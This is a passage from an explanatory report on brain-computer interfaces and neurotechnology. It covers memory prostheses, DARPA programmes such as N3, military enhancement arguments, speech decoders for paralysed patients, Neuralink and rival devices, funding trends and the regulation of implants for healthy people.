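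The team concluded that people with a past brain injury benefited more than the others, but their figures depend heavily on the method. With the MIMO model, four patients without head injuries improved by 36% and five with serious head injuries by 10%. With a second method, those without head injuries improved by 14% and those with serious ones by 27%. Groups this small can easily differ by chance.

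The second method uses a fixed pattern for each kind of picture, such as animals or tools, instead of calculating a new one as the patient's neurons fire. In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, Roeder, She and colleagues (2024) tested it on 14 patients with five kinds of picture, which gave 67 usable combinations of patient and picture type. Recognition was significantly better in nine combinations and significantly worse in five. When the researchers deliberately used the wrong pattern, such as the one for buildings while the patient looked at a plant, recognition improved in seven combinations and got worse in nine.

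The correct pattern did somewhat better than the wrong one, but the evidence is weak. Each patient had only six or seven trials with the matching pattern for each kind of picture. The test's statistical power, its chance of detecting a real effect of the expected size, was only about 10%. Significant results from such a test also tend to exaggerate the true effect.

The results for patients with intact memory matter most for enhancement. Of the six patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain, five improved on at least one kind of picture. None of the four patients with intact memory improved on any kind after the same treatment. Four people are too few to rule out a benefit, but the trial provides no evidence that memory implants would help healthy adults.

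According to Codon, more than 40 patients eventually tried the hippocampal prosthesis. Kernel, a neurotechnology company, licensed some of the technology but dropped it after about a year and turned to non-invasive devices. Mo, Zhao and colleagues warn that other researchers have drawn overly broad conclusions from such small groups (*Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*, 2026).

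### Stimulating when memory is about to fail

The Pennsylvania team, led by the psychologist Michael Kahana, tried to detect when the brain was recording a memory badly and to help by stimulating it, rather than by writing the memory's own pattern into it. Their patients, who also had temporary electrodes for epilepsy, studied lists of words and later recalled as many as they could.

Software first learned which brain signals came before a remembered word and which before a forgotten one. It used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of signals *s* into a probability:

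*P*(recall) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ).

If the probability was low while a patient studied a new word, the equipment delivered a burst of current to the lateral temporal cortex, on the side of the brain. *Closed-loop stimulation of temporal cortex rescues functional networks and improves memory* (Ezzyat, Wanda and colleagues, 2018) first reported a benefit. *A Control-Theoretical System for Modulating Hippocampal Gamma Oscillations*, by researchers who contributed to the project, reports an average gain of 15% across 40 participants.

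The benefit depended on the timing and position of the stimulation. Bursts at random times did not help, according to Nia Therapeutics, the company Kahana co-founded to develop the method. In a study of 47 patients, *Functional and anatomical connectivity predict brain stimulation’s mnemonic effects* found an improvement only when the electrode was near white matter, the bundles of fibres that connect brain regions. Stimulating the hippocampus at a steady rate has often made memory worse. These conditions make the method more credible, because a general effect of excitement or expectation would not depend on the electrode's position. They also mean a badly placed implant might do nothing or cause harm.

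Nia's implant has 60 channels across four brain regions. The company has tested it in three sheep, and software could detect from their brain activity whether they were moving or standing still. Detecting when a person is about to forget a word is harder, and the team has done it only with hospital equipment.

In March 2026 the FDA gave the implant a breakthrough designation for memory loss after brain injury. The designation speeds up review but is not an approval, and Medical Device Network reported that Nia had not yet applied for permission to run a first human study. Asharq Al-Awsat's *ابتكار واعد لعلاج فقدان الذاكرة بالذكاء الاصطناعي* gives 2027 as the planned start of trials. No patient has yet received the device described in Penn Today's *A ‘breakthrough’ to restore memory* (2026).

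### A million neurons

In January 2016 DARPA announced Neural Engineering System Design (NESD), a programme to develop an implant of about one cubic centimetre that could read from a million neurons and write to 100,000. Most research implants have a few hundred channels. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so the device would have reached roughly one in 86,000.

In 2017, DARPA awarded up to $65 million to five research organisations and Matt Angle's company, Paradromics. The projects focused on sight, hearing and speech, where a patient might benefit from finer detail. The agency had set its target for the number of channels before anyone knew how a person would use so many.

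Brown University's team made "neurograins", wireless chips about the size of a grain of salt that sit on or in the brain and send data to a thin patch outside the skull. In 2021 the team described recordings from 48 neurograins in a rat. In 2025 a team led from Columbia University described a paper-thin chip, tested in pigs and monkeys, that had 65,536 electrodes and could record from 1,024 of them at once. Because the chip lies on the surface of the brain, each electrode mostly picks up the combined activity of many cells, so the number of electrodes does not equal the number of neurons recorded.

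These were advances in engineering, and Paradromics went on to develop a clinical implant. But no NESD team reached a million neurons, and if Jiang is right, more electrodes alone would not make anyone think faster.

### Faster training through nerves and the scalp

DARPA's Targeted Neuroplasticity Training (TNT), which also began in 2016, aimed to help healthy people learn skills such as foreign languages, marksmanship and intelligence analysis at least 30% faster or better. Most teams stimulated the vagus nerve rather than stimulating the brain directly. This nerve runs from the brain through the neck to the organs and has a branch in the outer ear. Its activity triggers the release of chemicals in the brain that make connections between neurons easier to change, so a pulse at the right moment might strengthen whatever the person was learning.

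*Non-invasive peripheral nerve stimulation selectively enhances speech category learning in adults* (Llanos et al., 2020) tested whether imperceptible pulses at the ear could help 36 English speakers learn to tell apart the four tones of Mandarin Chinese. Those who received pulses with the two easier tones learned better than an unstimulated group, by about 13% on average. Pulses during the two harder tones gave no clear advantage. The study supports the idea that the timing of the pulses matters, but with 12 people per group and a single training session, it cannot show that a linguist would finish a year-long course sooner.

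Nerve stimulation may be more useful against fatigue. McIntire and colleagues reported in 2021 that Air Force personnel who stayed awake for 34 hours were more alert and did better on a multitasking test after stimulation of the vagus nerve at the neck than after sham stimulation. The 40 participants were healthy, but the treatment reduced a temporary loss of performance and did not raise them above their rested level.

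The military also tried a cheaper method, transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS), which passes a current of one or two milliamperes between electrodes on the scalp. The current is too weak to make neurons fire but may make them slightly more or less likely to fire. In a DARPA-funded experiment published in 2012, Clark and colleagues trained volunteers to spot hidden threats, such as bombs and snipers, in pictures. Those who received 2 milliamperes improved about twice as much as those who received 0.1 milliamperes.

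That result did not lead to a reliable way to improve thinking. In 2015 Horvath, Forte and Carter pooled studies of single sessions in healthy adults and found no reliable effect on any cognitive measure they examined. Critics objected that combining experiments with different tasks and electrode positions could hide a benefit in some of them. But in 2017 Medina and Cason used a different statistical method and also found no sign of a real effect in the published work on cognition and working memory. Steenbergen and colleagues found that a commercial headset made working memory worse.

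One physical reason for doubt is that most of the current may not reach the brain. In 2018 Vöröslakos and colleagues measured currents in human cadavers and estimated that skin, soft tissue and skull divert about three-quarters of it. Alternating currents may do better, since Grover and colleagues reported in 2022 that daily sessions over four days improved the memory of people over 65 for at least a month. But those volunteers had some decline to reverse, so young recruits may not benefit in the same way.

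### N3 and its six teams

DARPA's most direct attempt to connect healthy soldiers to machines was Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology (N3). DARPA announced the programme in March 2018 and a year later named the six teams and their lead scientists and described their methods in *Six Paths to the Nonsurgical Future of Brain-Machine Interfaces* (2019), though some press reports in 2026 called the programme secret. Codon puts N3's budget at $125 million or more.

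DARPA wanted a portable device that could read from and write to 16 independent channels within 16 cubic millimetres of brain tissue in 50 milliseconds. Each channel would cover one cubic millimetre, which holds tens of thousands of neurons. Several devices together could reach several parts of the brain. The agency suggested that soldiers might use them to control drones, defend computer networks or work with a computer on several tasks at once.

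The skull and scalp are the main difficulty. They scatter light and distort ultrasound as well as weakening electrical signals. The teams tried different ways round the problem:

| Team | Reading | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Battelle | Tiny particles near the neurons turn electrical signals into magnetic ones | The same particles work in reverse |
| Carnegie Mellon University | Ultrasound guides light into and out of the brain | Electric fields that interfere with one another at the target |
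| Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory | Light detects minute changes in active tissue | None planned |
| PARC | None planned | Ultrasound and magnetic fields together create local currents |
| Rice University | Scattered light reveals neural activity | Genetic changes make neurons sensitive to magnetic fields |
| Teledyne | Sensors detect the brain's weak magnetic fields | Focused ultrasound |

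Only four of the teams planned a two-way link. The term "nonsurgical" also covered more than headsets, since Battelle's method requires getting particles into the brain and Rice's requires genetically altering neurons. Al Emondi, the programme's manager, imagined that soldiers would put on the equipment for a mission and take it off afterwards, but they could not remove a genetic change in this way.

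The published results fall well short of the target. In 2022 Sebesta and colleagues, working with the Rice team, used magnetic fields to heat nanoparticles in the brains of genetically modified fruit flies. The heat activated chosen neurons and made the flies spread their wings in about half a second, which was unusually fast for the method but ten times N3's limit. In 2024 the Johns Hopkins team reported that a laser-based system could detect tissue movements of a few nanometres that accompany neural activity. These movements are a promising signal to read, but the team detected them with a laboratory instrument.

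DARPA planned human trials for the last phase of the four-year N3 programme. The agency's page now lists N3 as complete and gives no results. No team has published a demonstration of a wearable device that reads from and writes to a person's brain at the resolution and speed DARPA asked for. N3 has not produced an interface that healthy people could use to merge with AI, though DARPA may have learned a great deal about which methods fail.

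### The argument from the speed of war

Emondi argued for N3 much as Musk argued for Neuralink, except that the threat was an enemy rather than a superintelligence. He expected drones, AI and cyberattacks to make some conflicts too fast for people to manage with existing equipment, and he argued that a better interface would let commanders "remain meaningfully involved" in them.

The premise is plausible, because software can detect an intrusion and respond within a fraction of a second, and a side that waits for human approval may lose. But a person reacting to an attack has to take in the situation, judge what to do and give an order. An interface could speed up the first and last steps, but the judgement might take just as long as before.

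Suppose an officer supervises 100 drones and each needs one decision a minute. The officer takes four seconds to examine and judge each case and one second to point and click, so they can handle 12 cases a minute. An interface that made the pointing and clicking instantaneous would raise that to 15. The software would still have to decide the other 85, or those drones would have to wait.

DARPA's Cognitive Technology Threat Warning System, tested by 2012, is one good example of an interface that sped up part of a judgement. It used a camera and software to find possible threats in a landscape and showed them to a soldier at about ten images a second. An EEG cap detected the soldier's brain response to important images, using a method much like Donchin's in the 1970s. The software alone raised 810 false alarms an hour. With a soldier wearing the cap, the system raised only five an hour and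 still found 91% of the targets.

The soldier did not have to press a button for each picture, and the brain's recognition was fast enough to sort hundreds of images a minute. However, recognising a vehicle is a much simpler judgement than deciding whether to fire at it. The comparison was between the software with and without a soldier, so it does not show how much the cap improved on having the soldier press a button. Better image-recognition software would reduce the soldier's contribution.

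A very fast link could also remove a useful delay. *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements* (Schultze-Kraft and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which people played a game against a computer that used EEG to predict when they were about to press a pedal. Players could often cancel a movement after the computer had detected that they were preparing it, until about 200 milliseconds before the movement began. A weapon that fired at the first sign of preparation would fire while its operator could still cancel.

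Commanders can save more time by setting limits in advance on where a drone may fly or what a network defence may shut down, and letting the software act within them. People then exercise judgement before the fight, when they have hours to think. This approach has its own dangers, because nobody can foresee every case, but it does not need a brain interface.

### What defence analysts made of it

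Binnendijk, Marler and Bartels of RAND, an American research organisation that often works for the military, took a more favourable view in *Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2020). They asked people with military and technical experience to play through an imagined urban battle with several kinds of brain interface. The players saw practical uses, especially for sharing information and controlling machines as combat sped up. The RAND team also warned that an interface would give an enemy something new to hack, and that troops might not trust it.

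The scenario in a game of this kind specifies what the device can do, so the game can reveal what soldiers would want from a working device but is not evidence that the device will work.

In *Human Augmentation – The Dawn of a New Paradigm* (2021), the British Ministry of Defence and the German armed forces' planning office proposed treating the person as a platform, to be developed as deliberately as an aircraft or a ship. They argued that future wars would favour whoever combined people and machines best. Their definition of augmentation included drugs, exoskeletons, wearable sensors and better use of sleep and nutrition, as well as brain implants. Armies could adopt some of these much sooner than implants.

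JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, had been much more sceptical in its 2008 report *Human Performance*. The group asked whether an enemy might gain a dangerous advantage by enhancing its soldiers, and thought that sleep loss was a more immediate problem than any exotic enhancement. Its example was an imaginary soldier who needed only 1.9 hours of sleep a night, as little as a giraffe. An army of such soldiers would roughly halve its casualty rate, and its enemy would need about 40% more troops to compensate.

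Those figures fit a simple model of combat called Lanchester's square law, in which fighting strength grows with the square of a force's numbers. A soldier who is awake for 22.1 hours a day instead of 16 is available 1.38 times as long, and 1.38 squared is about 1.9. Nobody can make a soldier need as little sleep as a giraffe, and the model ignores terrain, supplies and surprise, among much else, but it gives a rough scale for judging an enhancement. An interface that lets a drone operator handle 15 cases a minute instead of 12 would be useful, but better sleep could help every soldier in the army.

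People often discount such doubts because they fear falling behind China. Chinese military writers have discussed brain interfaces and human enhancement for years, as Elsa Kania documented in *Minds at War* (2020). In a 2024 study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Hannas, Chang and colleagues examined Chinese papers on brain interfaces for people without a medical need. They found that the research aimed to improve cognition and even to merge human and artificial intelligence, and they judged it to be on track. Chinese government ethics guidelines that year allowed for non-medical interfaces under strict supervision.

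In December 2021 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and 11 of its institutes. It said they were supporting the Chinese military with biotechnology that included "purported brain-control weaponry". The department published no evidence that such a weapon worked. Research papers are better evidence that work is under way than that it has succeeded, as DARPA's own record shows. Public sources do not establish that Chinese troops use a brain interface in the field. The United States and China can still cite each other's research as a reason to continue their own, which would sustain funding even without results.

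### Spending and fielded devices

Little of the neurotechnology that DARPA paid for has reached troops or veterans. Dong Song, an engineer who worked on REMIND and RAM, told Codon that the agency leaves once a technology matures, and somebody else then has to pay for manufacturing and clinical trials. For a memory implant, that work includes designing new electrodes, because the ones in the earlier trials were temporary.

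The military's recent purchases are much more modest. In April 2026 the Air Force gave a division of AeroVironment, a defence contractor, $25 million over three years to develop sensors, diagnostics and materials for human performance. AeroVironment's *AV’s UES Awarded $25M AFRL Contract to Mature Human Performance Technologies* (2026) says these technologies have mostly remained at readiness levels 3 to 5, on a scale that runs to 9. Level 3 means tests have shown that the basic idea can work, level 5 that the parts work together in realistic conditions, and level 9 that the equipment has been proven in operation.

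Neurable, a Boston company, makes headphones with EEG sensors in the ear pads. According to Marine Corps Times, the Air Force is paying it to study whether the headphones can track a person's cognitive fitness, much as a sports watch tracks physical fitness. The official award record, *PRISM (Persistent Readiness Insight & Sensing for Mission optimization)* (2025), gives the amount as $1,200,553. HigherGov (2025), a database of government contracts, lists the work as running from June 2025 to February 2027, so the results are still to come.

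The headphones estimate the wearer's condition, as DARPA's Augmented Cognition programme tried to do two decades earlier, but they are easier to wear. They do not write to the brain or let the wearer command a drone. If they work, a commander might learn that a pilot is too tired to fly, which could prevent an accident. The commander would also gain information about the pilot's brain, and consent to that is difficult in an organisation where people must follow orders.

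The Army has a separate $1.9 million project with Neurable, also a prototype, to build sensors into protective headgear and measure how repeated blasts affect the brain (*EEG-Enabled Form Factors for Army Brain Health Monitoring*, 2024). Air Force Special Operations Command, however, ordered Neurable headphones in July 2024, under the description "Headphone for improved productivity". HigherGov (2024) lists the order's maximum value as $25,000.

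## Brain implants in patients and the money behind them, 2021–2026

Since 2021, brain implants have improved fastest for people who cannot speak or use their hands. University researchers have published most of the evidence. Private companies have raised large sums for similar devices, and some of their backers see patients as the first market and healthy people as a later one.

### Handwriting, speech and typing

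In 2021 Frank Willett and colleagues at Stanford University turned a paralysed volunteer's imagined handwriting into text, using two electrode arrays in the hand area of his motor cortex. According to *Neural Reconstruction in Disorders of Consciousness*, he imagined writing more than 30,000 characters while a neural network learned the brain activity that went with each one. He could then write about 90 characters, or 18 words, a minute. Handwriting suits a decoder because each letter has its own sequence of strokes, which makes the patterns of activity easier to tell apart than those for moving a cursor in a straight line to different keys.

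Speech decoders soon became faster. Researchers score them by word error rate,

WER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*,

where *S* is the number of words the decoder gets wrong, *D* the number it leaves out, *I* the number it adds, and *N* the number the person meant to say. *Invasive Brain–Computer Interface for Communication* gives results for an early sentence decoder from 2021, and Mavrych, Bolgova and colleagues (2026), in *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, compare two from 2023. The later results come from T15, the man with ALS whose implant served as an example earlier.

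| Year | Participant | Vocabulary | Words per minute | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Man with a brainstem stroke, electrodes on the brain's surface | 50 | 15 | 26% |
| 2023 | Woman with ALS, electrodes in the cortex | 125,000 | 62 | 24% |
| 2023 | Woman with a brainstem stroke, electrodes on the surface | 1,024 | 78 | 25% |
| 2024 | T15, electrodes in the cortex | 125,000 | 32 | 2.5% |
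| 2026 | T15, trying to speak aloud | 125,000 | 31 | under 1% |
| 2026 | T15, mouthing silently | 125,000 | 50 | 3.5% |

T15's decoder needed little training. According to *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, half an hour of attempted speech was enough for 99.6% accuracy with 50 words. The next day, after another 1.4 hours of training, the decoder handled 125,000 words with 90.2% accuracy. T15 later found that mouthing words silently was faster and less tiring than trying to voice them, though somewhat less accurate. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* puts ordinary smartphone typing at 36 words a minute, so he communicates faster than many people text but at about a third of the speed of conversation.

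The scores above come from tests in which the participant repeats sentences from a screen, which is easier than ordinary conversation. Card and colleagues report that T15 produced 183,060 sentences at home, of which 53.3% were right the first time, 12.9% he corrected, and 26.1% he rated mostly correct. If the decoder got 96.5% of words right and its mistakes were independent, about 68% of sentences of his average length, about 10.7 words, would contain no mistake. Fatigue, unusual topics and older versions of the decoder may account for some of the difference between 68% and 53.3%. T15 also marked strictly, so "cat" for "cats" counted as an error.

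Despite the errors, he used the implant for more than 3,800 hours without researchers present and kept a full-time job. His carers needed about 20 minutes each day to connect the equipment, and he could then use it for up to 19 hours. The connection runs through his skin, which leaves a lasting route for infection. Mavrych and colleagues also warn that results from one or a few participants can show that a method works but not how well it would work for most patients.

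Some users may prefer to type. In March 2026 the BrainGate researchers reported on two people, one with ALS and one with a spinal cord injury, who typed by trying to move their fingers as if using an ordinary keyboard. A decoder identified the intended keys, and a language model corrected the sentence. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) says the system needed as few as 30 sentences of training. The faster participant reached 22 words a minute, less than a fifth of an expert typist's speed, with a word error rate of 1.6%. The neurosurgeon Edward Chang, who was not involved, told Scientific American that this was among the fastest typing implants yet, as quoted in Smithsonian Magazine.

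### Streaming voice and inner speech

Someone who communicates through text on a screen finds it hard to interrupt, joke or stress a word. In 2025 Wairagkar and colleagues gave T15 a different decoder that turned his brain activity directly into sound. He could emphasise words, raise his pitch for a question and sing, as Scientific American's *Brain Implant Lets Man with ALS Speak and Sing* describes. *Full‐Stack Architectures for Intelligent Brain‐Computer Interfaces* reports a delay of under 10 milliseconds, short enough for him to hear himself and adjust.

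The voice was much less accurate than the text. Particle.news' *Brain Implant Enables Real-Time Speech for Man With ALS* reports that listeners understood nearly 60% of it. A text decoder can use the end of a sentence to correct the beginning, but a decoder that produces sound at once cannot correct what it has already produced. In another 2025 experiment, Littlejohn and colleagues produced speech in 80-millisecond steps for a woman with a brainstem stroke. She reached about 47 words a minute with a 1,024-word vocabulary.

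Both systems require the user to try to speak, which is tiring for someone with ALS. Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, tested whether imagining the words would be enough. They found signals of inner speech in the motor cortex of four people who could no longer speak intelligibly, and decoded imagined sentences in real time for three of them. With a 50-word vocabulary, the error rates were 14%, 24% and 33%. With a 125,000-word vocabulary, which two participants tried, they ranged from 26% to 54%. All three preferred inner speech to attempted speech because it took less effort.

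The decoder also picked up things that nobody had asked the participants to say. When two participants counted shapes on a screen, it detected rising numbers. When the researchers asked participants to think about something such as a favourite film quote, the decoder produced mostly gibberish. Kunz and colleagues showed two ways to protect privacy. They trained a decoder of attempted speech to ignore inner speech, and they kept the inner-speech decoder locked until the user imagined a keyword.

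For most words, inner speech looked like a weaker version of attempted speech, so a decoder trained only on attempted speech could also read some inner speech. This partly supports Bostrom's comparison of such an implant to a microphone, because the user still has to put the thought into words. The electrodes were in areas that control movement, so the experiment does not rule out richer content elsewhere in the brain.

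### Neuralink's results, mostly in its own words

The FDA rejected Neuralink's first application for human trials in 2022 but allowed the trials after the company dealt with the agency's safety concerns, according to Santhosh (2026), in *Elon Musk's Neuralink says it has 21 participants enrolled in trials*. In January 2024 surgeons in Phoenix gave the first implant to Noland Arbaugh, who was paralysed by a spinal cord injury. Musk said the goal was for someone like Stephen Hawking to communicate "faster than a speed typist or auctioneer", Fortune (2024) reported.

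Arbaugh had been using a tablet with a stick held in his mouth, which he could do only while sitting up. With the implant he could play chess and browse the internet lying down, and he once used it for 69 hours in a week. Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* (2024) says he reached 4.6 bits per second in his first session. Some of the threads then slipped out of his brain, and his daily best dropped to about 2. Engineers changed the software to make better use of the remaining signals, and he reached 8.0.

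Arbaugh said about 85% of the threads had detached, according to Popular Science's *85% of Neuralink implant wires are already detached, says patient*. That would have left roughly 10 of the 64 threads, with about 150 electrodes. His later scores support Donoghue's earlier finding that controlling a cursor does not require many channels. For the second participant, Alex, surgeons reduced both the brain's movement during the operation and the gap between the implant and the brain's surface. A month later, Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* on Alex reported no thread retraction. Musk said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that about 400 of Alex's 1,024 electrodes were providing signals.

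By January 2026 Neuralink had 21 participants and said that none had suffered a serious adverse event caused by the device. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) relays the company's claims that several participants had beaten the 8 to 10 bits per second (BPS) typical of mouse users, and that some people with ALS had typed 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. Neuralink's target for its VOICE speech trial was 140 words a minute. In October 2026 the company reported a new cursor record of 11.32 BPS.

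These bit rates come from the grid test described earlier. The usual formula is

*B* = log₂(*N* − 1) × (*C* − *W*) / *t*,

where *N* is the number of squares, *C* and *W* are the numbers of right and wrong clicks, and *t* is the time in seconds. On a grid of 900 squares, each correct click is worth about 9.8 bits, so 10 BPS means roughly one correct click a second. Someone who clicks on one letter a second types only 12 words a minute. That is close to what a reporter saw when Brad Smith, a participant with ALS, answered a question with his cursor. According to techyes, he took 77 seconds to type 16 words, or about 12.5 words a minute.

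The claim of 40 words a minute may still be true, because it involved a different way of typing. But Tesla North gives no error rate, so nobody can properly compare it with BrainGate's 22 words a minute at a 1.6% error rate. Neuralink has also shown its implant turning the brain signals of a man with ALS into audible speech, though TweakTown's *Elon Musk's Neuralink is now letting people talk with their minds* says real-time translation is still a goal.

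Neuralink has published little that independent researchers can check. The publications listed on its website up to December 2026 include a preprint on the motor cortex and early speech results from a conference, but no full journal article on safety and performance across its participants. A video can easily show cursor speed, but readers need complete records to know how many participants had retracted threads, poor signals or infections. The participants' accounts are good evidence that the device has improved some lives.

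Musk suggested in the August 2024 podcast that implants might reach a megabit per second in five years. Neuralink's record rose about two and a half times, from 4.6 bits per second at the start of 2024 to 11.32 in October 2026. Reaching a megabit per second by 2029 would require a further increase of about 88,000-fold.

### What the FDA allowed in November 2026

On 25 November 2026 Neuralink announced that the FDA had allowed it to start LINK, a pivotal trial, meaning one whose results are meant to support an application to sell the device. The company called it the first pivotal trial of an implantable brain-computer interface in the United States. By then more than 30 people had received Neuralink's implant in earlier feasibility studies, which let a company find problems and change the design. *First UK patient uses thought to control computer hours after Neuralink implant*, from the NIHR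 UCLH Biomedical Research Centre, describes one such study at two British hospitals.

The LINK trial will enrol Americans severely paralysed by ALS. unwire.hk's *Neuralink 腦機試驗獲批 首評估「漸凍症」患者長用操控電腦* (2026) lists some of the conditions: participants must have little or no use of their hands, have a reliable carer, and expect to take part for about 24 months. The trial will measure whether they can control digital devices, whether this makes them more independent, and how safe and reliable the implant is over time. Neuralink did not announce how many people it would enrol.

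The permission does not let Neuralink sell the implant. The company still needs premarket approval, the FDA's route for the riskiest devices. Antena 3's *Neuralink a primit aprobare în SUA pentru un implant* notes that even a successful trial would not bring approval automatically. The review could take 12 to 18 months, according to a US commission's estimate cited by unwire.hk. If the last participant joined at the end of 2027 and Neuralink waited the full 24 months before applying, the FDA would decide between late 2030 and mid-2031. Neuralink could apply sooner if the trial's main results do not depend on the full two years.

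In June 2026, surgeons first pushed Neuralink's threads through the dura, the membrane around the brain, without opening it. The new method may be safer and quicker, but results from the old method cannot show whether it is.

### Four other devices

Neuralink's competitors have made different choices between safety and detail.

| Device | Position of the electrodes | Number | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
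| Synchron's Stentrode | In a vein beside the motor cortex | 16 | Ten people in its first two trials |
| Paradromics' Connexus | In the cortex | 421 | FDA permission in 2025 for a small speech trial |
| Precision Neuroscience's Layer 7 | On the surface of the brain | 1,024 | FDA clearance in 2025 for up to 30 days of use |
| NEO, from Tsinghua University and Neuracle | On top of the dura | 8 | Approval for sale in China in 2026 |

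Synchron's surgeons reach the brain through a blood vessel in the neck. In its US study of six people, Synchron reported that the device caused no deaths or lasting increases in disability over a year. The electrodes pick up a blurred signal, which is enough for clicks and simple selections but has not produced speech like T15's.

Paradromics aims to restore speech using fine metal wires that record single neurons. Its *Clinical Study* advertises a benchmark of more than 200 bits per second with a total delay of 56 milliseconds, which the company measured in sheep by playing sounds and decoding them from the auditory cortex. The result is good evidence of how much information the hardware can carry, but the sheep were hearing sounds, not trying to communicate, so it cannot be compared with T15's speech or a Neuralink user's clicks.

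Precision's thin film rests on the brain without entering it. Surgeons can use the film to map a patient's brain during an operation or for some days afterwards, but the company cannot sell it as a permanent implant. Mavrych and colleagues point out that clearance for short-term use requires much less evidence than approval for permanent use.

NEO does the least of the four but has gone furthest commercially. A user with a spinal cord injury in the neck imagines grasping, and the implant triggers an air-powered glove that closes the hand. Its eight electrodes sit outside the dura, the brain's outer covering, which the surgeon leaves intact, and they can reliably detect one intended movement. In March 2026 China's medical regulator approved the system for patients with these injuries. The approval suggests that a modest device with one well-defined benefit can reach the market before a far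 more capable one.

### Public budgets and private rounds

The US government has been cutting its main programme for basic research in this area. President Obama announced the BRAIN Initiative in 2013 to develop better ways to record and influence brain activity, and it has supported much of the academic research behind present implants. Its funding at the National Institutes of Health fell from $680 million in the 2023 financial year to $402 million in 2024 and $321 million in 2025. Much of the drop occurred because extra funding scheduled under a 2016 law peaked in 2023, and Congress did not replace the money lost after that.

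In China, by contrast, seven government bodies issued a joint plan for the brain-interface industry in 2025. Its targets are technical breakthroughs by 2027 and two or three globally influential companies by 2030. The ruling party's proposals for the next five-year plan also named brain interfaces among the industries of the future. China's total spending is hard to establish because national ministries, cities and state-backed funds all contribute.

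Private investors now provide much more money than the BRAIN Initiative. Neuralink raised $205 million in 2021, $280 million in 2023 and $650 million in 2025. Medika TV's *Implanturile cerebrale ale Neuralink vor fi testate în Marea Britanie* put Neuralink's total funding at about $1.3 billion and its value at about $9 billion. Synchron raised $200 million in November 2025, and Merge Labs raised its first round in January 2026. The three companies' latest rounds came to about $1.1 billion, more than three times the BRAIN Initiative's 2025 budget.

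Almost none of that money came from sales. Neurotech Reports' *BCI Competitors Race to Rack Up Human Participants* (2025) did not name a market leader because the companies generally had no revenue, but it reported that no other kind of neurotechnology had attracted as much venture capital in 25 years. The merger argument's fourth claim was that medical and military demand would pay for the technology. Governments did pay for the early research, including DARPA grants for the devices that Synchron and Paradromics later developed. Since then, much of the money has come from investors who expect demand that does not exist yet.

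The American medical market alone may be too small to satisfy investors. Neuralink estimates that 180,000 Americans live with quadriplegia and about 18,000 more suffer a paralysing spinal cord injury each year. If an implant and the surgery cost $100,000 and one in ten of these people bought it, existing patients would bring in $1.8 billion once and new injuries would bring in $180 million a year. A company worth $9 billion would need to sell in many more countries, treat more conditions or find healthy customers. Contrary Research, which writes for investors, says Neuralink plans to explore voluntary implants for enhancement once it has shown the device is consistently safe.

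### Merge Labs, Conduit and the hope of avoiding surgery

A healthy person is more likely to accept an interface that does not require brain surgery. Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, launched in January 2026 with about $252 million in funding. Its largest investor was OpenAI, which Altman also runs, so the investment is weak evidence that outsiders found the technology convincing.

Merge Labs wants to replace electrodes with molecules that interact with neurons and use ultrasound to carry information in and out of the brain. Ultrasound can already read some brain activity indirectly, because active neurons draw more blood and a scanner can detect the change from the echoes. In 2024 Griggs, Norman and colleagues used this method to predict which of eight directions a monkey was planning to move in. Rabut and colleagues scanned a man through a clear window that surgeons had put in his skull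 after an injury, and could tell whether he was resting or playing a video game.

The skull weakens and distorts ultrasound, so most healthy people would need a similar window or much better equipment. Blood flow also lags behind neural activity by a second or more, which is too slow for conversation. The molecules are meant to solve such problems by making neural activity visible to ultrasound or making neurons respond to it. Researchers have used gene therapy to make neurons in mice fire in response to ultrasound. No one has published a two-way version of the system in a person, and putting new genes into a healthy brain would raise its own safety questions. DARPA's N3 programme tried closely related ideas and did not produce a working headset.

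The start-up Conduit hopes to turn thoughts into text with sensors outside the head. In *Research Team Collects 10,000 Hours of Neuro-Language Data for Thought-to-Text Models*, nee1r describes recordings from thousands of people over six months and calls the collection the largest of its kind. Conduit plans to train a large model on these recordings so that it can decode a new user's thoughts with little or no preparation. Larger datasets have improved many kinds of AI, so this is worth trying, but the company selects its own examples and has an interest in optimistic forecasts. *Advances in neuroprostheses*, a review from May 2026, finds that language devices based on EEG are still too slow and impractical for wide use.

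Meta has published more detail about a similar project. It recorded nine volunteers for ten hours each and trained its decoder on about 22,000 sentences. The volunteers were typing the sentences, so the decoder could use brain signals for finger movements instead of having to detect unspoken thoughts. They wore a magnetoencephalography (MEG) device, which measures the brain's faint magnetic fields and normally needs a shielded room. The healthy volunteers had already typed the text being decoded, but Meta presents the method as a possible aid for people who cannot communicate.

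### From patients to healthy buyers

A company that wanted to sell an enhancement implant in the United States would still need the FDA's approval, because the legal definition of a medical device includes products intended to affect any function of the body, whether or not the user is ill. The agency has to weigh the probable benefit to health against the probable risk of injury. T15 regained conversation and kept his job, which can justify a serious risk. That risk would be harder to justify for a healthy buyer, who might only save ten seconds when asking a chatbot a question.

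Even a small surgical risk becomes important when many people have the operation without a medical need. If 1% of operations caused a serious injury, implanting 100,000 healthy people would seriously injure 1,000 of them. Implants also wear out, and replacing one requires another operation. The first users would not know what a device does to a healthy brain over 30 or 40 years, because trials so far have followed patients for only a few years.

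The law does not rule out cognitive implants for healthy people. The FDA has approved breast implants for healthy women who want them for cosmetic reasons, so it can accept a benefit other than treating disease. But a cognitive implant requires brain surgery, and the buyer cannot see the result in advance as she can with a breast implant. The maker would first have to show in a trial that healthy users gained something valuable, and an ethics committee would have to approve brain surgery for that trial before there was evidence of the benefit.

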